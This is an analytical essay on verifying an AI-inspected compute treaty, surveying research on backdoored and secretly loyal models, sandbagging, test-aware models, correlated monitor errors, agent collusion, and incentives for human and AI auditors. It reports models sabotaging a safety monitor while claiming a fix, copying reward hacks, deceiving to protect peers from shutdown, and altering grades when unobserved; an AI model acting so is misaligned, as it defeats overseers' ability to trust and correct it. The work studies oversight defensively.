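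One result does favour the examiner. Most published backdoor attacks on language models put mislabelled examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a secret key can't protect the trigger if the model learns it only through those labels, because a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn it too. Making the trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also make it too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger succeeded or failed together.

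This helps a company worried about poisoned public data, but it helps the Chinese engineers much less. They have no examples of the trigger, and probably wouldn't get any until after the inspector had let something through. The Americans also control the whole training process, including the random numbers, so they aren't limited to poisoning labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

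Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user chooses a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Each of the three questions looks random, so each has a 15 percent chance of a wrong answer. The chance of at least one wrong answer is at most 45 percent, so the final answer is right more often than not. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the answer to one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user almost never asks for that sum directly.

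Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some kinds of prediction, including cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. Their results hold whether or not the model is honest, but they require the correct answers to have a known mathematical structure. Nobody has identified such a structure for deciding whether a set of computing records describes a banned training run. There is no obvious way to split the records into random-looking pieces, get a verdict on each and add up the verdicts.

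Cruder kinds of washing have weaknesses too. China could train the model a little further to try to disrupt anything hidden, but the 2022 work showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs are, but an attacker who expects the noise can prepare larger changes.

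A better option may be to stop the supplier from choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The supplier would also have to prove that the training followed the agreed procedure, which takes much more computing than the training itself. But this only works when the client has specified the procedure and is paying for computing power. If the Americans also design the training, as they presumably would, they could hide something in many other choices.

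### Searching for hidden aims

An attacker may not be able to build anything as sophisticated as these constructions, so it is also worth testing auditors on hidden behaviour that people have actually put into language models. The usual test is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a secret flaw and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four teams of researchers. The model had a hidden aim, which its trainers had taught it to conceal. The aim was reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that graded it without doing what its developers wanted. Three of the four teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

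People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly, and describes them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent working alone found the hidden aim 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it got stuck on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so the 42 percent may overstate their ability. The most useful tools were a search engine for the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a model as it runs. A treaty examiner who received the weights but not the training data could not use the search engine.

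For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and taught the models not to confess. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58 percent with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied document openings for the audited model to continue.

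Some behaviours are easy to expose with the right tool. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditing agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model. But on the models trained hardest to conceal their behaviour, average success was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A state that wanted to plant a hidden behaviour would presumably put at least as much effort into concealing it. Better auditing agents should raise these success rates, though better models may also conceal more.

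*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most sobering result for a treaty. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and an inspector that sandbagged would miss violations it was able to recognise. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged on some tasks, and had 160 person-hours and access to the models' internals. They classified only one model correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. Coin tosses would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right.

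Part of the trouble was that the other team had given the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which made them look suspicious. A state could do the same to waste an examiner's time.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct worked example restored its full performance on that task. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. If China only wants an inspector that works, it could train the American model on examples of well-disguised violations without knowing whether it had been sandbagging. However, Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks did not restore performance. If the inspector fails only when a secret phrase appears, training on examples without the phrase may not fix that failure. The Americans would also want to examine the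 retrained model, since the Chinese could have planted something in it during retraining.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. One of the models Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how this can mislead an examiner.

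Researchers had trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but had not trained them to hide it. In one test, a supposed employee demanded that the model release another AI model without authorisation. The model's private reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that, if the situation was a test, refusing might win trust and more freedom later. The reasoning then included the question, "Is this real or a test?" The model refused the request, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as evidence of good character.

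The human auditor in this experiment caught all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models, with two hours to work and access to the models' reasoning. The automated auditing agent, working alone, flagged only one of the saboteurs. It had found incriminating behaviour in all three, but lost the evidence when it summarised roughly 2,100 conversations. The human auditor found it again by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In one of them, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that it had fixed the problem.

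A clean result is much weaker evidence of honesty if dishonest models can recognise the tests. Suppose China initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the inspector is dishonest. Its tests catch 90 percent of the dishonest models that don't recognise them, and never accuse an honest one. If no dishonest model would recognise the tests, a pass reduces the chance of dishonesty to about 1 percent. But if 80 percent would recognise them and behave well, a pass only reduces it to about 8 percent, and China would have learned almost nothing from six months of work.

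In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case. This is reassuring about models that would sabotage openly, but it is weaker evidence about any that could tell the test from ordinary work.

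An AI inspector may be easier to test realistically than a coding assistant. Its job is to read records and return a verdict, so examiners can plant violations in genuine records and make a test look almost exactly like its normal work. This would make it hard for the model to behave well only during tests. Such tests wouldn't expose a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the examiners wouldn't know the phrase.

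Examiners could also try to detect lies from the model's internal activity. The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) that, without reliable lie detection, nobody can be confident that a model's behaviour in an evaluation reflects its real dispositions. Its researchers trained a model to slip the word "incidentally" into its answers about physics and to deny having any hidden goal. The model kept denying it under hostile questioning and admitted the goal only when given a password.

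FAR.AI is more optimistic about tools that look inside the model, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the sandbagging game, a lie detector of this kind caught one of the sandbaggers, but the honest models' odd habits also set it off. In *AuditBench*, tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best conversational tools. Neither result would persuade a government that already suspected its rival.

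### Secret loyalties and where a model came from

For a treaty, the most worrying hidden aim would be a secret loyalty, a disposition to serve a particular party's interests. Banerjee and Aarne explain that a sophisticated secret loyalty, unlike a basic backdoor, needs no trigger, because the model would look for opportunities to help that party in many different situations. A monitoring model loyal to Washington might interpret every ambiguous American record generously and every ambiguous Chinese one with suspicion, yet each verdict would be defensible on its own. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models did not yet have the awareness and independence for this, but might acquire them soon.

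Researchers have already built a simpler version. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme, harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. The models did this only under narrow conditions and otherwise acted as normal assistants. Auditors who could only converse with the models or prompt them in unusual ways had little success in detecting the loyalty. Telling them which politician to look for helped, but detection remained low. The Chinese engineers would have a good idea whom an American model might secretly serve, but these results suggest that this wouldn't be enough to detect the loyalty.

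Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger could identify poisoned examples even when only about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, though with more false positives than when the share was higher. This is the best argument for guarding a model's provenance, the history of where its data came from, who handled it and what they did to the model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting the model throughout that history. Developers would restrict access to their systems and keep logs that nobody can alter. They would filter the training data and record its origins, test the finished model, and continue to monitor it in use. If China could follow this process from the start, it would not have to deduce the model's entire past from its weights. But the records are only useful if they are true, so they would need to be checked using attested hardware, which are chips that can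 certify what they have run.

The United States may not want to show China the data behind one of its best models, and China might not be able to review all of it anyway. The two sides could instead borrow Wheeler's idea of choosing the second tool after the attack. They could pick, perhaps by lot, from openly available models that predate the treaty, then train the chosen one together on data that both have examined. The original builder could hardly have planted a trigger for rules that did not yet exist. The model might still favor its builder's country in general, so the choice of models would still matter. Most of the builder's original data would also remain unchecked, but the treaty-specific training data would be small enough for both sides to inspect.

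### What a pass is worth

Testing is good at measuring competence. If China plants 300 violations, chosen at random from a well-defined kind, and the inspector reports every one, China can be 95 percent confident that the inspector misses fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. China can rerun the test with American and Chinese names swapped to look for crude favouritism. It can compare fingerprints of the weights taken before and after installation to confirm that nobody has replaced the file. People will probably catch a model that sabotages openly if they read the transcripts.

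China can't infer from those 300 successes how the model would handle a record containing a phrase that only the Americans know. They also don't rule out a model that behaves well until a violation is important enough. More tests of the same sort won't help, and neither will a second model that shares the first one's errors or an examiner who favours one side.

On present evidence, China could reasonably let the American model sort through millions of records and flag suspicious ones, as long as China also searched a sample itself. Relying on the model alone to clear the largest computing jobs would be unwise.

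## Collusion between monitoring and monitored systems

If China can't fully trust the American inspection model, it can add a second model and treat a computing job as clean only when both clear it. How much this helps depends on why a monitor would not report a violation it detected.

A monitor might fail to report a violation because it doesn't notice it. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so a disguise that fools one may fool the other, even if neither is trying to hide anything. A monitor might also notice the violation but judge it too leniently, because the work resembles its own or because other systems have done the same thing without consequences. Or it might understand the violation and deliberately help conceal it. Only this last case is collusion in the ordinary sense, but the verifier receives the same "no violation" report in all three.

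### How much a second monitor adds

Suppose each of two monitors misses a violation with probability *p*. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the monitors always miss together. The probability that both miss is

*p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss a fraction *p* of violations and their errors have correlation *r*, the fraction that gets past both is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). The first term is the rate for independent monitors, and the second comes from the overlap in their errors. With *p* = 0.1, 1 percent of violations get past two independent monitors. If *r* = 0.6, 6.4 percent do, so the second monitor catches only about a third of the violations the first one misses, instead of nine tenths. Better monitors have the same problem. With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.6, about 0.6 percent of violations get past both, 60 times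 the rate for independent monitors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

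Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping if they tend to make the same errors. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from American, French and Chinese developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer for each item was the majority label from a hundred people. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People also disagree about some of these items, but Kohli estimates that this shared difficulty explains only about 7 percent of the panel's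 shortfall in accuracy.

More accurate models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models were more likely to make the same mistakes if they shared a developer or basic design, but accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

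Nobody was trying to fool the models in these studies. A state hiding a training run would look for a disguise that fools both inspectors, so their errors could be more correlated on its violations than on ordinary questions. The parties could at least plant violations themselves and measure the correlation on those, instead of assuming it is zero.

### Leniency and imitation

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for each model's accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model 41 percent. Judges tend to accept mistakes they would have made themselves. An inspector closely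 related to the AI systems that do a company's research might therefore be too easily convinced by their explanations.

Models are more lenient still when they review their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk, presenting each action either in a fresh conversation or as something the model had just done. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction when the code appeared as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

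None of this requires a plan to deceive anyone. Simply telling a model that it had written the code didn't produce the bias, and the bias was weak or absent when another model had really done the work. An inspector that starts each case in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of the bias. But developers who test a monitor only on other systems' work will overestimate its reliability if they later use it to check its own work.

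Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so a correct solution would fail. An agent could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone.

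Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Catching the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Perhaps agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

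Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Over the next few rounds, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

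One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model isn't a safe choice just because it is a Claude model. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Vaid's agents were writing code, not inspecting anyone, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a team of AI inspectors would probably keep a file of past cases. If one inspector wrongly cleared a disguised training run, the file would then contain an accepted precedent for clearing the next one.

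### Models that protect other models

There is also evidence that models deliberately cover for each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, in scenarios where another model faced shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect it by giving misleading answers, interfering with the shutdown or pretending to comply. Nobody had asked them to do this, and they had only read about their past dealings with the other model. They protected models that had cooperated with them more often, at rates of up to 99 percent, but also protected some that they recognised as uncooperative.

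Some of the scenarios resembled an inspector's job. According to Fortune (2026), a model assigned to grade another sometimes graded it accurately when it thought people were watching and altered the scores when it thought they weren't. The researchers, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, don't know why. They suggested to Fortune that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents or be imitating the way people protect those they care about.

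The 99 percent figure is the highest rate in any condition, not a typical one. A model that shields another from shutdown might also still report an illegal training run. But the penalty for such a run could well be deleting the model it produced, and an AI inspector would have that information. One model can also protect another without any agreement between them, so looking for secret messages would not detect it.

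*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) studied AI agents that make market decisions. Telling the agents that people would monitor their behaviour or reasoning generally reduced collusion only slightly. In one condition, agents colluded significantly more after hearing that someone would read their reasoning, though the reasoning they wrote did not noticeably change.

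### Choosing monitors that fail differently

Choosing models from different companies is an unreliable way to avoid shared blind spots. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average error correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

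*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists some likely reasons for correlated errors: companies train on overlapping public data, build on the same base models and use the same tests. Using a different type of system may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were also correlated with those of another kind of automated judge. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave together instead of counting suppliers.

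Hossain and colleagues got better results by mixing strong and weak models. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models whose weights anyone can download. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but could still be useful as a second opinion. By a rough calculation from these averages, two leading models would both be wrong in 4.8 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for a leading model and a small one. However, the small model would also flag many innocent jobs, and someone would have to look into each one.

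Using inspector models from different countries helps more against sabotage than against innocent mistakes. The United States might plant a backdoor in its own inspector, but it would struggle to plant one in a Chinese inspector. A treaty that requires both models to approve each job therefore gives good protection against loyalties planted by either country, even if the two models make many of the same mistakes.

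The monitors can also read different evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of a forged invoice, where three strong models that all read the same forged e-mail may all approve the payment. If three cheaper models each read a different source, the forgery fools only the model that reads it, and the other two can catch the fraud. In a treaty, one model could read the job records, another the electricity data and a third the chip purchases. The prover would then have to falsify all three sources consistently, which is much harder than finding one disguise that fools three similar models.

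Keeping the monitors apart would help against imitation. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one. Handing over to a fresh agent with only the first one's written notes removed most of this effect, lowering the figure to 39 percent.

But isolation would also prevent monitors from warning each other. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when one teammate had cheated and nobody objected. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. A reasonable compromise would let monitors warn people at any time, but see one another's verdicts only after submitting their own.

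Isolation is weaker against deliberate cooperation. A monitor has to read what the monitored system produces, so it can't be completely cut off from it. Two copies of the same model may not even need to communicate, because each can work out what the other would do.

### Could a large group of AI systems collude?

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent collusion even among AI systems far more capable than they are. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting trustworthy answers from many untrustworthy systems by having them check one another. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged publication of the argument around 1990, according to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints it with comments from 2025.

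Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when a few participants with similar histories and aims can talk freely, observe each other's actions and deal with each other repeatedly, and when their plan can survive a defector. Designers can reverse each of these conditions by using many different systems, giving some of them the job of finding fault with the others, restricting who can communicate with whom, and using fixed models that keep no memory of earlier cases. If a single honest report is enough to expose the plan, collusion requires every participant to stay silent. Drexler adds that most of these measures are good engineering anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

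Critics reply that twenty systems much smarter than their designers would notice that they could all do better by cooperating. They wouldn't need to share goals, as long as each preferred dividing the gains to leaving people in charge. They might not need to talk either, if each could predict that the others would cooperate on the same terms. Drexler thought that ruling out such a promising approach required something closer to a theorem than a general appeal to the systems' intelligence. An intermediate view is that two very capable systems probably would collude, but a large and carefully designed group probably wouldn't.

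The intermediate view seems the most plausible, and it counts against several of the proposals for policing AI developers. The two AI systems that negotiate the treaty in *AI 2027* have almost every advantage for colluding on Drexler's list. Laboratories that monitor each other in pairs would be in a similar position. A treaty could make collusion harder by using dozens of AI inspectors with narrow tasks and no memory. Any one of them could raise an alarm, though each would also add false alarms.

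Even then, the inspectors would be less diverse than Drexler's argument needs. Kohli's nine judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent ones. Correlated mistakes don't prove that models would also agree to deceive people, but the shared training behind the mistakes might also give them shared inclinations. The eight models that protected their peers came from six different developers. And if all the inspectors miss a disguise without colluding, none of them will have anything to report.

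### Why rewards alone are not enough

The verifier could make reporting more profitable than colluding, instead of making collusion difficult. This works only if the reward is larger than any bribe. A prover facing a fine of $10 million would pay a monitor almost that much to stay quiet, so the monitor's reward for reporting must be at least $10 million. It must be higher if the monitor risks being falsely accused in return for reporting.

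A large reward also tempts the monitor to invent violations, so someone has to check its accusations, and that checker faces the same temptation. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) analysed a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. Suppose an investigation exposes a false accusation 90 percent of the time. To deter a monitor from making one for a $100 reward, the fine must be at least $111. The next monitor then needs a reward of at least $111 to refuse a bribe, which requires a fine of $123 for its own false accusations, and so on. After 20 steps, the reward exceeds $800.

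Strulovici proved that no limited budget can keep a chain of monitors honest if the monitors are purely selfish, investigations are imperfect, and neighbours in the chain can make deals. Strulovici thinks that arranging the monitors in a circle, as Hurwicz suggested, doesn't solve the problem, because each monitor then has indirect influence over its own monitor.

### Paying monitors to find planted violations

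*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for its own accuracy, which avoids the need for an endless chain of monitors. An earlier version (Rahman 2010) introduces the contract with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the money in the till each night and report whether it matches the bills. Bob can skip the counting if she pays him a fixed wage, and he can report a mismatch every night if she pays him a bonus for finding one.

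Ann solves this by occasionally taking money from the till without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts.

Rahman's main example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The employer gives Friday secret instructions, usually to work but sometimes to be idle. Friday gets paid for working only if Robinson reports that he worked, and Robinson gets paid only if his report matches Friday's instructions. This keeps both of them honest without a second monitor.

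Suppose checking costs Robinson $1 of effort and the employer tells Friday to be idle 5 percent of the time. Robinson receives 1/0.95, or about $1.05, for correctly reporting work, and 1/0.05, or $20, for correctly reporting idleness. If he doesn't check, he earns $1 on average whether he always reports work or always reports idleness. If he checks, he earns $2 and spends $1 on effort, which leaves him with the same $1, so slightly higher payments would make checking the better choice. The payment for correctly reporting a planted violation has to grow as these violations become rarer, reaching $1,000 if they occur one time in a thousand.

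Rahman also answers the general regress. If a monitor departs from its instructions in a way that could change its reports, the employer can arrange a situation that exposes the change and set the payments to discourage it. If the departure could not change the reports whatever anyone did, the monitor is still doing its job and the employer needn't care.

Many organisations already test their staff in similar ways. American airport security superimposes pictures of bombs on the X-ray images its inspectors watch. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to test the guards, and police departments have dropped wallets full of marked money near their own officers.

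### Would this work on AI monitors?

Testing an AI inspector with planted violations should work against ordinary carelessness. The parties could mix the violations into the inspector's normal work, use the results to train it, and replace it if it missed too many. Its reward would be training instead of money, though the parties could also pay whoever supplied the model. The tests would keep measuring the inspector's accuracy long after the initial examination.

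It is much less convincing for a model with a secret loyalty. Rahman's contract can require very large payments, and it is unclear what payment would stop such a model from telling the one lie that serves its loyalty. The regress argument also assumes that the employer can arrange any situation that would reveal a bad monitor. This assumption fails if the monitor has a planted backdoor, because the employer doesn't know the trigger.

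The planted violations also have to stay secret. In Rahman's example, Friday knows when he has been told to be idle and could sell that information to Robinson. Rahman admits that the contract can't prevent this with only one worker, though it can with two. A treaty could keep the prover from knowing about the planted violations by having someone insert altered records on their way to the inspector. But whoever did this would need access to the prover's records and would have to make convincing forgeries. If the inspector could tell a forgery from a real violation, it could report only the forgeries.

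Rahman's scheme fails if either the worker or the monitor also plays the employer. In a treaty between equals, each state is a worker whom the other wants monitored, so neither can fill that role. Strulovici points out that the employer and the worker could also collude. For example, a state might run a banned job and, when the inspector reports it, have a friendly official acting as the employer say that it was only a test.

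The parties could prevent that particular trick fairly easily by having a neutral body list the planted violations in advance and give both states a hash of the list. The hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. The neutral body would reveal the list afterwards, and any reported violation that wasn't on it would count as real. The states would still have to trust the neutral body not to leak the list beforehand, but that requires less trust, and of a more familiar kind, than relying on an AI model's character.

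### When one honest verifier is enough

Ideally, a monitoring system would tolerate many dishonest monitors. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that needs only one honest verifier. It is meant for networks in which strangers rent out their computers to run language models and might save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the customer paid for.

Other computers in the network, the verifiers, check the work by repeating part of the calculation. They can process the whole text of the customer's answer at once because it already exists, which takes only about 1 percent of the computing needed to generate it word by word. Since most of the work will be honest, a verifier could skip the check and always approve. To prevent that, each verifier first commits to its verdict and to the intermediate numbers from its calculation. The system then requests a random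 selection of those numbers. A verifier that did not do the calculation can't produce them and loses a deposit.

The scheme adds a form of peer prediction, which rewards people for how well their reports fit those of others when the correct answers aren't known. Wang and colleagues reward reports that match those expected from an honest majority. They also make checking look like ordinary work, so a computer usually can't tell the two apart and behave well only when checking.

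One honest verifier is enough because it can identify the exact number that is wrong and prove the error, no matter how many others have approved the work. A treaty could use this approach to confirm that a data centre ran the model it declared.

No one can settle whether a job is a disguised training run by repeating a calculation, so an honest AI inspector that disagreed with nine others could not prove it was right. Rewarding inspectors for agreeing could make matters worse, because models with the same blind spot would be rewarded for missing the same violation.

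## Capture of those who own, pay and instruct the monitor

An AI inspector is captured when an interested party chooses the model, pays its supplier, writes its instructions or receives its reports. That party can then mislead everyone else, so the inspector can be useless to the verifier even if it is honest, competent and free of backdoors.

A company that chooses its own inspector can avoid detection even when every candidate is honest. If five honest inspectors each have an independent 30 percent chance of overlooking a particular violation, a company that can try all five in private before naming one has an 83 percent chance of finding at least one that misses it. Whoever writes the instructions can also keep a violation from being found, because an inspector told to look only for large training runs will ignore a model that the company improved by other means. A ministry that receives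 the only copy of an honest report can suppress it.

Payment captures the monitor more slowly. A supplier that wants its contract renewed can make each new version of the monitor a little less sensitive. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from human auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor. The auditor is supposed to measure pollution on three visits, then send a report to the plant and the state regulator.

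*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' readings with independent measurements at the same plants. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the standard, but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

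Gujarat already had rules against this. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing a false report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

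The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
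- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest people. Plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

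The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their work, a plant could still bribe them. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the measurements.

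### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but the same conflict of interest arises wherever a company hires its own auditor. A regulator could collect a fee from every AI company and assign auditors at random. Random assignment would give less protection than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies and few qualified auditors. Each auditor would expect to work for the same companies again, perhaps as a consultant.

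Some kinds of AI audit are harder to recheck than others. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and so should two teams that give the same model the same test, provided the company has kept that exact version. But there is no comparable way to measure whether a company's safety culture is adequate. An AI inspector is easy to recheck in one respect, since another party can run the same weights and instructions on the same stored records. This would reveal an altered verdict but not a loophole in the instructions, because both runs would use the same instructions.

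Violations were also common in Gujarat, so a few rechecks were enough to reveal a dishonest auditor. If a banned training run happens once in five years, rechecks will almost always confirm that a clean report was correct, and regulators will learn little about how the auditor would handle a real violation. An AI regime would therefore need both rechecks and planted violations, like the money that Rahman's restaurant owner secretly takes from the till.

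The plants cleaned up because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. Honest reports about AI companies would probably have much less effect if nobody could penalise the companies.

### The White House accord

The current American arrangement resembles Gujarat's old one. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the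 reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

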